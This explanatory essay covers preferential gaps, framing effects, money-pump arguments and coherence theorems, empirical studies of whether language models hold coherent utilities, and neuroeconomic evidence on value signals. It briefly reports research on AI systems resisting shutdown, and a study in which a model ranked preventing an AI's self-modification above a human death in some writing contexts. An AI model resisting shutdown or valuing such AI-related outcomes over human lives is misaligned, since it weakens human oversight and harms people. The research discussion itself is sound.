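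Someone whose choice changes with the description of the options may have a preferential gap. In *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, the psychologists Sher and McKenzie describe a person who values a mug at somewhere between $5 and $10, with no exact amount at which she is indifferent between the mug and the money. If she takes the mug under one description and $7 under another, she hasn't chosen anything worse by her own standards, because she ranks neither above the other.

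She still needs some way to act when her preferences give no answer. *Choices without preferences* (Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie, 2025) compares several, using simulated traders who held two goods, each with two qualities, and who definitely preferred one good to another only if it was better in both respects. When an offer was unclear, some traders chose at random, some refused it, and some treated their own earlier arbitrary choices as precedents. After 50 rounds, the random traders often held goods that were definitely worse than those of traders who followed either of the other policies. They held definitely better goods in 0.24% of the comparisons with traders who refused unclear offers, and never in the comparisons with traders who followed precedents. But following precedents requires a good memory, and refusing worked better when traders were likely to forget their earlier choices.

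These results make two apparent faults look sensible. An owner who keeps his mug is refusing an unclear trade, and a student who prices a trackball in line with an arbitrary price for a keyboard is following a precedent. Both policies prevent a person from ending up, after a series of arbitrary choices, with something she definitely likes less.

Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie also asked 470 students about an imaginary mug. On average, sellers would part with it for anything above $11.23, and buyers would buy it for anything below $7.02. The other students did not own the mug and only chose between it and some money. Some of them named the smallest amount they would take instead of the mug, which averaged $9.50, and others named the largest amount they would turn down to get the mug, which averaged $7.36. So a gap of about $2 appeared even without ownership. A similar gap appears when people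 use vague words. In an Italian study, the shortest man that people would call tall was 181.5 cm on average, and the tallest man they would call not tall was 160.5 cm, presumably because they hesitated to say either about the men in between.

Incomplete preferences probably explain part of the endowment effect, but perhaps not all of it. In the original experiments, choosers valued the mug at almost the same amount as buyers did, and far below sellers. Loss aversion predicts this, since only sellers would lose a mug, whereas a preferential gap is only consistent with it. But Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024), in *Caution and Reference Effects*, derive an endowment effect from people's caution when they are unsure how to trade one good against another, without giving losses any extra weight. A preferential gap from $16 to $56 would be surprising for a keyboard with a price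 in the shops, so some of the influence of the social security numbers looks like simple error.

### When a new description is a new option

The polite dinner guest Erna is based on an example by the economist Amartya Sen, whose guest takes an apple from a full bowl but not the last one. This breaks the common requirement that someone who picks nothing over a particular apple should not pick that apple when more are added to the bowl. But the guest is equally considerate of others in both cases, and Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are inconsistent without also knowing what the person is trying to do.

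In defending transitivity, Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other. Under this rule, taking the last apple is different from taking one of many, but saving 200 people out of 600 is the same outcome as letting 400 of them die.

Without some such rule, anyone can construct a utility function to fit any behaviour whatever. Include the circumstances of each choice in the description of the options, then assign 1 to whatever the person chose and 0 to everything he passed over. A man who would pick the certain programme when he reads about lives saved, and the gamble when he reads about deaths, gets these utilities:

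| Option, including its wording | Utility |
|---|---|
| Certain programme, worded as lives saved | 1 |
| Risky programme, worded as lives saved | 0 |
| Certain programme, worded as deaths | 0 |
| Risky programme, worded as deaths | 1 |

He maximises this function perfectly, and so would someone who chose by tossing a coin. The function can't be used to predict what either of them will do next, because it only lists what they have already done.

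Anyone who thinks people may care about whatever they like will still find Broome's rule hard to accept. If a man sincerely says he minds the word "die" more than the deaths, Broome can call his preferences inconsistent only by first denying that he has a good reason for minding it more.

Sometimes a description does change the outcome. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people may feel a loss less keenly if they think of it as the cost of some benefit, or as a small change in their total wealth. Someone who picks the less painful way to think about an unavoidable expense is responding to a real difference in how she will feel. By contrast, an official who describes people with the disease as saved does not make them any better off.

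### Frames that carry reasons or information

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that a person can rationally prefer an option under one description and reject it under another, while knowing that both describe the same thing. His example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who must sacrifice his daughter so his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter would be the same act. Each description brings out a real reason, and Bermúdez thinks someone who considered only one of them would understand the situation less well.

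This is persuasive about the reasons, but less so about the preferences. Agamemnon could have one partial preference as a commander and another as a father, without yet having an overall preference. Sher and McKenzie describe such conflicts in a similar way, citing Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who is torn between looking after his mother and fighting the Nazis. He accepts the duties of a son and of a citizen but has no higher principle for reconciling them, so a description that emphasises one duty may sway his choice. To prevent this, he would have to decide how much each duty matters, which would be a new judgement about his values.

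Bermúdez's defence doesn't extend to the disease problem, and he treats such experiments as a separate kind of case. Students who answer it typically don't notice that the two versions are equivalent, and people tend to revise their answers when someone points this out, whereas Agamemnon knows from the start that the descriptions he faces are equivalent. The word "saved" also doesn't reveal a reason that the word "die" hides, since the people who live and the people who die are equally relevant in both versions. The mugs are closer to Bermúdez's cases if owners know that they could have had the same choice without owning anything and still feel that giving the mug up is different from not getting it.

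Descriptions can also affect choices by conveying information. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The tea is the same in both cases, but the guest learns something about the host from the offer of cocaine. Similarly, a coach who says that a player misses 60% of his shots is probably less impressed than one who says that he makes 40%. Sher and McKenzie point out that the demand for invariance assumes that equivalent descriptions convey no such information, and they have argued that many do. A patient who hears a doctor quote a survival rate may reasonably take it as encouragement.

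It is harder to find extra information in the wording of the disease problem. "200 people will be saved" might suggest that the writer favours that programme, but the students had been told to treat the figures as exact scientific estimates, and there was no official whose opinion they could infer. Extra information explains the mug results even less well. When the price tags stayed on, everyone could see what a mug cost in the shop, and sellers still asked for twice the amount at which choosers preferred money to a mug.

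### Errors and values

Showing people both descriptions at once helps separate errors from values. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to make two decisions together. In the first, 84% chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87% chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Most students, 73%, made both choices, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected would have given a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in both cases.

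| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| The two popular choices | Win $240 | Lose $760 |
| The two unpopular choices | Win $250 | Lose $750 |

The unpopular combination is $10 better whatever happens. When 86 other students saw the combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. The students who had chosen the worse one did not want to be $10 poorer, so they could correct this inconsistency without changing anything they value.

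A person can also stop responding to the wording of the disease problem without losing a value, since hardly anyone cares about the wording for its own sake. But she then has to decide whether saving 200 people for certain is better than taking a gamble that might save all 600. Either attitude to risk is reasonable, as Gaines remarks, and the person's values may not favour one. Correcting the framing error can therefore leave her with a decision she has never made.

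Other cases mix an error with something people do value. Tversky and Kahneman report that people liked a hypothetical vaccine more when they read that it fully protected against one of two equally likely strains of a virus than when they read that it worked half the time, though either vaccine would cut their risk from 20% to 10%. They suggest that people buy insurance against worry as well as against risk. Freedom from worry is worth having, but part of the relief here depends on forgetting that the other strain can still infect you. Someone who remembers this will feel less relief, but will value peace of mind as much as before.

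The theatre example is harder to judge. Of the people who imagined losing a $10 note on the way to a play, 88% would still pay $10 for a ticket. Of those who imagined losing a ticket they had already bought for $10, only 46% would buy another. Both groups are $10 poorer and have no ticket, but Tversky and Kahneman think the second group adds the prices of the two tickets together and is unwilling to pay $20 for a play. For most people this is probably an accounting mistake that they would correct if they compared the two situations. But someone who keeps a strict entertainment budget because she can't otherwise control her spending has a reason to stand by her refusal to buy another ticket.

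The mug owner might likewise learn that he would have chosen $5 over the mug if he had never owned it. If he then sells it for $5, his earlier refusal was a mistake. If he still refuses, he may dislike parting with his things, which is a value, even if a slight one. Or he may have no settled price for the mug and be keeping it until he gets a clearly better offer.

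## Money pumps and whether they show a defect

A mug owner who refuses trades he is unsure about may miss a bargain, but he keeps his mug. Someone with cyclic preferences seems more vulnerable, because a trader can always offer him something he prefers to what he has and charge him a little for it. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it could have kept for free. Many philosophers think that anyone open to such trades has irrational preferences, and some researchers use the same argument to predict that advanced AI systems will have coherent preferences.

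### The dean's three contracts

In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a university dean in 1955 has three contracts, and a newly hired professor already holds the first.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case he gets more prestige for only slightly less money. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. The dean hints that any change of contract will cost $20, and the professor pays each time:

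| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | C | $20 |
| Second | C | B | $40 |
| Third | B | A | $60 |

He now has the contract he came in with and $60 less, and the dean is already nodding towards contract C again.

The scheme depends on several assumptions about the professor. He trades whenever he prefers the dean's contract to his own, and he treats each offer as if it were the last. He cares about money throughout, since otherwise the $60 would be no loss to him. Each of his preferences is strong enough that he would give up something he would rather keep, such as money or an hour of his time, to act on it. His preferences and the value he places on contract A stay the same during the meeting.

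The weakest assumption is that he doesn't look ahead. If he doesn't know what the dean will offer next, he may lose money because the dean knows more than he does, which doesn't show that he is irrational. Gustafsson therefore requires that the victim of a pump know every offer in advance.

### Looking ahead and sticking to a plan

Suppose the dean announces all three trades at the start. The professor can then reason backwards from the last one. By then he would hold B and have paid $40, and he would pay another $20 to get A. Accepting the second trade would therefore leave him with A and $60 poorer, while refusing it would leave him with C and $20 poorer. He would rather have C, so he would refuse. Accepting the first trade thus means getting C for $20, which he prefers to keeping A, so he makes only that trade. Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats this pump.

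He then constructs another that works against people who do look ahead. The dean makes the following offers in order, and the meeting ends as soon as the professor accepts one.

| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps A and pays $20 | Hears offer 2 |
| 2 | Swaps A for B, free | Hears offer 3 |
| 3 | Swaps A for C, free | Keeps A, free |

The professor knows that he would accept offer 3, since he prefers C to A. Refusing offer 2 would thus leave him with C, and he prefers B to C, so he would accept offer 2. Refusing offer 1 would then leave him with B, and he would rather pay $20 and have A. So he pays at once, although he could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. With a longer series of similar offers, the dean could get more than $1,000,000 from him, if his preferences among the contracts stay the same when the dean adds an equal sum to each.

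Reasoning backwards often relies on the doubtful assumption that people will go on choosing rationally even after they have done something irrational. This pump mostly avoids that assumption, because the professor's first rational choice ends the meeting. Gustafsson also grants that the professor is right to pay, given what he prefers. But he objects to the preferences themselves, because they prevent the professor from getting the free contract, which he could have had by saying no three times.

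The professor could instead plan in advance to refuse every offer and stick to that plan. Quinn similarly advised the self-torturer to pick a setting in advance and stop there. Gustafsson considers six versions of this reply and rejects them all. If the professor still prefers C to A at offer 3, keeping to the plan means choosing against his preference. If making the plan changes his preferences, so that he no longer wants C, he has escaped by giving up the cycle, which is what the argument is meant to support. If making the plan leaves him unable to accept later offers, he has an option that the original problem didn't contain, and Gustafsson could add that option to the problem and make it too expensive to use.

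The professor could also care about keeping to his plans, in which case refusing C at offer 3 isn't against his preferences. Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational to care about this for its own sake, because by then the reasons for making the plan no longer apply. He thinks it is also irrational to hate being exploited so much that you would turn down a good deal to avoid it, since what you could have had earlier is a sunk cost. He admits that this restricts what people may rationally prefer, which purely formal theories of rationality do not do.

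This seems the least convincing part of his argument. Many people take pride in keeping their resolutions, and it is hard to see why they should stop. If a person can reasonably value keeping a resolution, the professor can keep his cyclic preferences without losing his money.

The professor may also object that no dean will ever do this to him. Gustafsson replies that whether someone is rational can't depend on whom he happens to meet, so preferences that would force a person to pay for nothing in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. He says explicitly that he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences have bad effects. Whether they will cost a particular person money depends on how many people like the dean there are.

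Some critics think that money pumps prove too much. Suppose a woman with ordinary preferences receives an endless series of offers, each worth more than the one before. Each trade looks good, but if she accepts them all, she must give everything back and pay a penalty, which leaves her worse off than when she started. Gustafsson replies that if she looks ahead, she can't be rationally required to accept them all, because she would foresee the penalty and refuse the first. But wherever she stops, she passes up a certain gain. He concludes that missing a gain is not a sign of irrationality, and that only paying for something you could have kept for free is.

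### A pump for preferential gaps

People with preferential gaps can also lose money, although none of their preferences conflict. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. She has no preference between them, and adding a dollar to either one doesn't give her one. If she owns the egg, she might swap it for the album, then give up the album and a dollar to get the egg back. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with the same egg and a dollar less.

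Nothing forces her to make the second swap, so this money pump isn't a reliable way to take her money. Gustafsson's improved version has four offers, and again the trading ends when she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps the egg and pays $1 | Hears offer 2 |
| 2 | Keeps the egg and pays $2 | Hears offer 3 |
| 3 | Swaps the egg for the album, free | Hears offer 4 |
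| 4 | Swaps the egg for the album and pays $1 | Keeps the egg, free |

He assumes that she is cautious, meaning that she won't make a choice that might leave her with something worse than she could get otherwise, unless it might also leave her with something better. At offer 4 she could accept or refuse. If she refuses offer 3, she may therefore end up paying $1 for an album she could have had for free, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to the free album. So she would accept offer 3. That makes offer 2 a choice between the album and the egg minus $2, and again she could choose either. If she refuses offer 1, she may therefore end up with the egg minus $2, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. So she accepts offer 1 and pays $1 to keep an egg she already owned.

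Gustafsson's arguments for independence, continuity and the rest of transitivity all assume that preferences are complete, but his argument against cycles does not. If the money pump for completeness fails, he still has a case against the professor, but no case that everyone should maximise expected utility.

Thornley thinks it does fail. Someone with gaps can follow a policy of never choosing anything she considers worse than an option she has already turned down. In the two-step version, the woman who gave up the egg will not accept the egg minus a dollar, so she keeps the album. In the four-step version, once she has refused to pay $1 for the egg, she won't pay $2, and once she has refused the free album, she won't pay $1 for it. She ends up with either the egg or the album without paying anything.

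The policy also never makes her act against a preference, as long as her preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming. If it did, it would have to rule out some option, Y, because she had turned down a better one, X, and leave her with a third option, Z, that she likes less than Y. By transitivity, Z would also be worse than X. Everything still open to her would then be worse than X, and with foresight she would not have turned X down.

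Gustafsson concedes that his money pump for completeness would fail if rationality required people to keep to a plan whenever they don't prefer to break it. He rejects this requirement because he can't see what would be wrong with breaking the plan. At offer 4 the free album is gone, and she has no preference between the remaining options. She can still follow the policy, even if he is right that rationality doesn't require it. Thornley is interested in how advanced AI systems will behave, and a system that follows the policy will not lose money. He also has a practical motive, since he hopes that AI systems with preferential gaps could be useful without resisting being switched off.

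For years, people who write about the dangers of AI have cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk pursuing dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examined these theorems and concluded that none of them shows this. Dominated strategies do not appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem or in a similar one by the statistician Leonard Savage. Arguments about bets that are certain to lose constrain only a person's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money pumps do connect incoherence with loss, but the arguments have debatable premises, and they might not apply to an agent that fails to satisfy any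 one of them.

Readers of Thornley's argument on internet forums objected, among other things, that a woman who resolves always to take the album over the egg minus a dollar has in effect formed a preference for the album. If she keeps doing this, she will fill the gaps in her preferences one at a time, and an observer will eventually be unable to tell her from someone whose preferences were complete all along. Thornley agrees if preferring only means reliably choosing. But if it also means trying to make the preferred result more likely whenever she can, following the policy doesn't amount to having a preference. He adds that she fills a gap only when offers happen to form a money pump, so she may never fill them all.

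Another objection is that the policy requires her to remember every option she has turned down, and an agent with limited memory might do better to settle its preferences permanently. Simulations by Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie partly support this, since the simulated traders who followed their own precedents did well only while they could remember them. A further worry is that the policy protects only an agent that is free to refuse offers.

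### Committees with a veto

Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences loses out even if nobody exploits it. In their example, the two of them, John and David, have to share a pizza and have the following utilities.

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

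Two people share a pizza. When someone offers to trade it for a different one, either of them can veto the trade. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the pair does too. But the pair has no preference between anchovy and either of the others, because whichever way the swap went, one of them would veto it. No utility function fits this pattern. If having no preference meant equal utility, mushroom and pepperoni would both have to equal anchovy, and so each other.

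The vetoes can leave the pair stuck with mushroom. John won't let them trade it for anchovy, although David loves anchovy and they might later have traded it for pepperoni. So they sign a contract under which John gives up his veto on trading mushroom for anchovy with some probability, and David gives up his veto on trading anchovy for pepperoni with some other probability. They set the two probabilities so that they will end up with anchovy exactly as often as before.

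Suppose they would get mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 20% without the contract. If the contract moves 10 percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and another 10 from anchovy to pepperoni, the figures become 20%, 30% and 30%. Each man gains 0.1 in average utility. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a gain is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. An agent that keeps taking these gains will end up maximising a utility function. Wentworth had earlier argued the opposite, that a committee with vetoes could avoid exploitation indefinitely without becoming a utility maximiser.

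A person with several values may work like a pizza committee, with each value able to block a trade. If so, filling the gaps would serve every value better on average without changing any of them, which would make the gaps a good example of a separable fault. But the argument assumes that each value comes with amounts of utility, so that a loss today can be weighed against a likely gain tomorrow, and that the same expectations about future offers apply to all the values. Wentworth and Lorell mention the problem with the second assumption. They also point out that John and David think about the future when they sign the contract, but not when they trade.

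Thornley replies that if John and David look ahead while trading, and know that they can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, they can agree to do both. His rule for such agents is to reject any sequence of trades if another is at least as good for every member of the committee and better for at least one, and to choose freely among the rest. By following this rule, they get the pepperoni without a contract and still have no preference between anchovy and the other toppings. If they don't look ahead, they will never know that they could have had pepperoni, so missing it gives them no reason to change. In his view, Wentworth and Lorell have shown that a far-sighted designer might want to give complete preferences to a short-sighted agent.

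Even the designer won't always gain. Suppose a short-sighted agent has no preference between A and B, and picks A with probability *p*. Two situations are equally likely. In the first, choosing A leads to an offer of something better than B, and in the second, choosing B leads to an offer of something better than A. The agent goes wrong if it picks B in the first situation or A in the second. The chance of that is ½(1 − *p*) + ½*p*, which is ½ whatever *p* is, so making the agent always choose A, or always B, wouldn't reduce it.

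Wentworth answered that real agents, however far-sighted, seldom know which offers are coming, and that small decision trees leave this out. Thornley thinks his rule can handle this uncertainty. If there is an even chance that the pepperoni offer will arrive, trading mushroom for anchovy is a gamble, and the committee can compare that gamble with keeping the mushroom. But he concedes that an agent with a gap between two options has no reason to avoid acquiring a preference between them, because whichever it then chose would be acceptable to it now. Incomplete preferences might therefore disappear by accident even if they survive every money pump.

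### Why a loss should lead to coherence

Both sides assume that an agent which loses out has a reason to become more coherent, and the researcher Katja Grace has asked why. The professor is $60 poorer after three trades, each of which he thought was worth more than the $20 it cost. He could infer that something is wrong with his preferences, or equally that paying $60 for the contract he already had was good, since it consisted of three improvements. Grace also suggests that an agent which values an apple at both $1 and $2 can reach almost any position through fair swaps, so by its own standards becoming less coherent might be as good as becoming more coherent.

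The professor can reply that three successive improvements make the end better than the beginning only if his preferences are transitive, and they aren't. When he compares the two directly, he prefers the contract plus $60 to the contract alone. But that is one preference against three, and the pump shows only that he can't satisfy all four.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also written mainly by Grace, gives four conditions for the risk of loss to change an agent. The agent must be able to detect that its preferences are incoherent. The likely losses must be large enough to be worth its attention. The agent must respond to them by becoming coherent, rather than deciding that losing money is good. And it must be able to alter its own preferences. People often fail the first condition, as Tversky's students did when they denied having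 made circular choices. Whether people who do see their losses then change has to be tested by experiment. AI Impacts concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, but it may often be too weak to matter.

The same page includes a guess about what an agent would be like after becoming coherent. A creature that sometimes pays ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen would probably settle on a price of about twelve, and would be unlikely to develop an unrelated desire, such as wanting to ride a dolphin. If that is right, becoming coherent usually leaves an agent's values roughly unchanged. But the agent has still decided something, because it had no fixed price before and now has one.

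One limit of the argument is that it relies on the professor's own values to show that his preferences are defective. His $60 is a loss only because he cares about money, and getting contract A back is no gain only because he wants contracts for their pay and prestige. If he liked haggling with deans, he might think the afternoon was worth $60. So the argument presupposes that a person with cyclic preferences still has values, which he can serve well or badly.

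The other limit is that he can't tell from the pump which preference to drop. Like the academic on his free Saturday, he could break the circle by giving up any one of the three. Perhaps he treated $500 as nothing and failed to notice that twice $500 is $1,000, which is a mistake he can correct. But if he has never settled how much rank is worth, the dean has given him a good reason to settle it without helping him do so.

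### Whether capable AI becomes coherent

If avoidable losses push agents towards coherence, more capable AI systems should have more coherent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found signs of this in language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, with only A or B allowed as an answer. They asked each question several times with the events in each order, and recorded how often a model chose each event.

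They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their model, an event's utility varies at random around an average, so that the same question can get different answers on different occasions. If event *x* has average utility μₓ and variance σₓ², and likewise for *y*, the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is ½, the formula gives Φ(1), so the language model should choose the better event about 84% of the time.

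This described the larger language models better than the smaller ones. In the largest, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three events, compared with a quarter if coin tosses decided each choice. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

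The money pump argument predicts the decline in cycles, but money pumps may have nothing to do with it, since Mazeika and colleagues observed no model losing anything through a cycle and then becoming more consistent. They suspect that the utilities of larger models resemble one another because the models learn from much the same text. Learning from that text could also explain their coherence. The study also measures completeness only indirectly, by how decisively a model answers. A model that has to say A or B can't report a preferential gap. To find one, the researchers would have had to improve an option slightly and see whether the answers changed.

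Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did something close to that. They took 100 statements from the same collection and added three better and three worse versions of each, making 100 ladders of seven steps. An AI model drafted the versions, and the researchers discarded any ladder whose order another model could not reproduce. They then had 16 configurations of language models choose between every step and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A model with coherent preferences should choose a better version over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse version. If a model picks the fourth step 50% of the time and the fifth step 48% of the time, it fails the test for that ladder and that alternative.

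On average, the models passed 59.5% of these tests, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%. But when they compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, so they could usually tell which version was better. A model may therefore prefer an improved statement to the original, the original to some alternative, and the alternative to the improved statement. A search for cycles within a fixed list will miss this cycle if the improved statement isn't on the list.

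The test counts a single small dip as a failure, even though the choices mostly rose with the quality of the statement, and a curve that never falls could account for about 93% of the variation in them. It also passes a model that always picks the alternative, because that model's choices never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed the most tests, but its choices showed a statistically significant trend in only 58% of them, the smallest share of any model, so some of its passes probably came from choices that didn't change with quality. The model that scored 10.1% had only its initial training, and the researchers scored it from its probabilities rather than from repeated answers. Without it, the average is 62.8%.

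Six of the models took the test both with and without reasoning, which means working through a problem in writing before answering.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

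Reasoning helped five of the six models, and helped the smallest GPT model most. Size didn't help as consistently, since the middle GPT model did better than the largest one both times. If more reasoning removes an inconsistency, that inconsistency was probably a mistake. But the benefit varied by topic. On ladders about life and species, the average was 68% among models without reasoning and 89% among those with it, whereas on personal freedom it was 38% and 39%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models absorbed real disagreements from their training text, and that more reasoning doesn't resolve them. The idea is attractive, but the evidence for it here comes from four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom.

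Both studies asked their questions outside any task, which is not how people normally use these systems. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models similar choices during tasks such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also in a neutral setting with no task. They collected 122,500 choices about 50 events from each model and worked out a separate set of utilities for each setting.

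The overall ranking hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, and saving lives ranked above receiving money in every setting. Yet 60.8% of the events moved up or down by a statistically significant amount between at least two settings. The rates at which a model would trade one event for another changed more. For the median pair of events, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and the sum of money equivalent to a human life could nearly double. These ratios become erratic when one of the utilities is close to zero, so the median is a better guide than the extremes. In a companion experiment on how one model ranked countries, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the question did so in 10%.

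These results don't contradict Mazeika and colleagues as directly as they may seem to. A model could have transitive preferences within every setting but different preferences in each, like the adviser who picks whichever meeting place is nearest that day. That would be variability or a framing effect, and searching for cycles within one setting wouldn't reveal it. Sensitivity to the setting also didn't decrease with capability. Claude Sonnet 4.6, probably the most capable of the five models, was among the most sensitive, and the smallest model was the least sensitive.

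Whether this is a fault depends on whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user wanted written. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate the two. A good ghostwriter would also argue differently in a school essay and a Reddit post. But some of the changes are hard to explain as differences in style. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one human death in six of the seven world regions the researchers asked about, compared with none in the neutral setting.

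## How the brain represents value

Mazeika and colleagues inferred the utilities of language models entirely from the models' answers. Neuroscientists who study people and monkeys can also record activity inside the chooser's brain. If they found a quantity there that worked like utility, inconsistent choices might be noise around a ranking the brain already contains, and removing the noise would not change the person's values. If the brain contains no such quantity, the true ranking that some economists hope to recover may not exist.

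### Evidence for a single scale

A subjective value signal is brain activity that rises and falls with how much an option is worth to the chooser. *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2006) reported such signals in monkeys that chose between juices in varying amounts. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad inferred how much a monkey valued each juice from its choices. For instance, if a monkey takes one drop of apple juice as often as three drops of water, the two are worth the same to it. As the monkeys chose, the researchers recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies on the underside of the brain behind the eyes.

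*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three groups of neurons in monkeys choosing between juices. Some fired according to the value of one of the juices on offer, others according to the value of the juice the monkey chose, and others only according to which juice it chose. Their firing did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right. In later experiments, the firing of such neurons also varied with how long the monkey had to wait and how hard it had to work. Male monkeys would give up some juice to look at pictures of females, and the neurons tracked the value implied by this trade.

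In monkeys, neurons that encoded the value of apple juice responded the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or water. Comparing fixed values can't produce cyclic preferences, so a monkey with such preferences would need values that change with the alternative, or some other way of choosing.

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, so they mostly use brain scanners, which track blood oxygen as a rough guide to activity. The 2024 review *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes an experiment in which people valued money, snacks and trinkets. The more they would pay for an item of any kind, the more active was one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobe. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* (2015) found a similar pattern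 across four categories of goods, which held whichever category the researchers left out.

These correlations don't prove that the signals cause choices, but electrical stimulation offers better evidence. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Barack (2025) explains in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* that stimulating a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex while the animal looked at one option made it favour the other, as though the current had disrupted the valuation.

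### Whether the brain computes values at all

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally chooses by comparing the values of the options. They define a value as a single number for each item, on a scale that covers every kind of good and measures how much better one is than another. They accept that people can work out such numbers when they need to, but think people make many choices without them. For example, a thirsty person doesn't have to put a value on an orange and a car to know which one will help.

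Hayden and Niv argue that because experimenters infer value from choice, anything that influences choice will correlate with value, including attention and the vigour of a movement. In an early study of monkeys, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. Hayden and Niv think this looks like the result of a comparison, whereas a value signal should be an input to one. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai think the same neurons encode values on a scale that adjusts to the available options.

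In the imaging study *Distinct contributions of prefrontal, parietal, and cingulate signals to exploratory decisions* (2026), people could accept what they had or explore further. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex tracked the value of whichever option they were about to choose. This activity could be a general value signal, or it could reflect a decision already made elsewhere in the brain.

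Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value on a single scale, they should respond the same way to a new pair of pictures, each promising 0.1 ml of juice, as to one picture promising 0.2 ml. Their response should also stay the same when an experimenter changes a preference without changing the juice's value, for example through mere exposure. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tested whether the signals add up in this way. Even a positive result would leave what they call the neuroeconomic relativity problem. To tell a value neuron from a preference neuron, a researcher needs a case where the animal prefers the less valuable thing, but the only measure of value is what the animal prefers.

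They also describe how an animal could choose well without values. In some learning algorithms, the learner keeps only a policy, a set of tendencies to act, and strengthens the tendency towards any action that turns out better than expected. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The learner may end up always taking the third, with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then gets the most juice possible, but its tendencies don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

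Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that this learner still depends on a common scale. It adjusts its tendencies by the total reward that follows each action, and those totals combine food, safety and whatever else the animal seeks. The animal therefore uses the scale to learn, even if it doesn't consult it when choosing. Sripada adds that the alternatives are unwieldy. With 100 goods, a brain could store 100 values on a common scale. Storing an exchange rate for each pair instead would take 4,950 rates, and the brain would have to revise many of them whenever one good changed.

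This reply is persuasive about learning, but it is less useful for repairing inconsistent preferences. If a woman's choices come from tendencies shaped by past rewards, she may have no stored values to consult when two of her choices conflict. Sripada also distinguishes a scale in the brain from the utility function of economic theory. A number in the brain can influence choice and still vary with context, so finding one would not show that a person has a coherent ranking.

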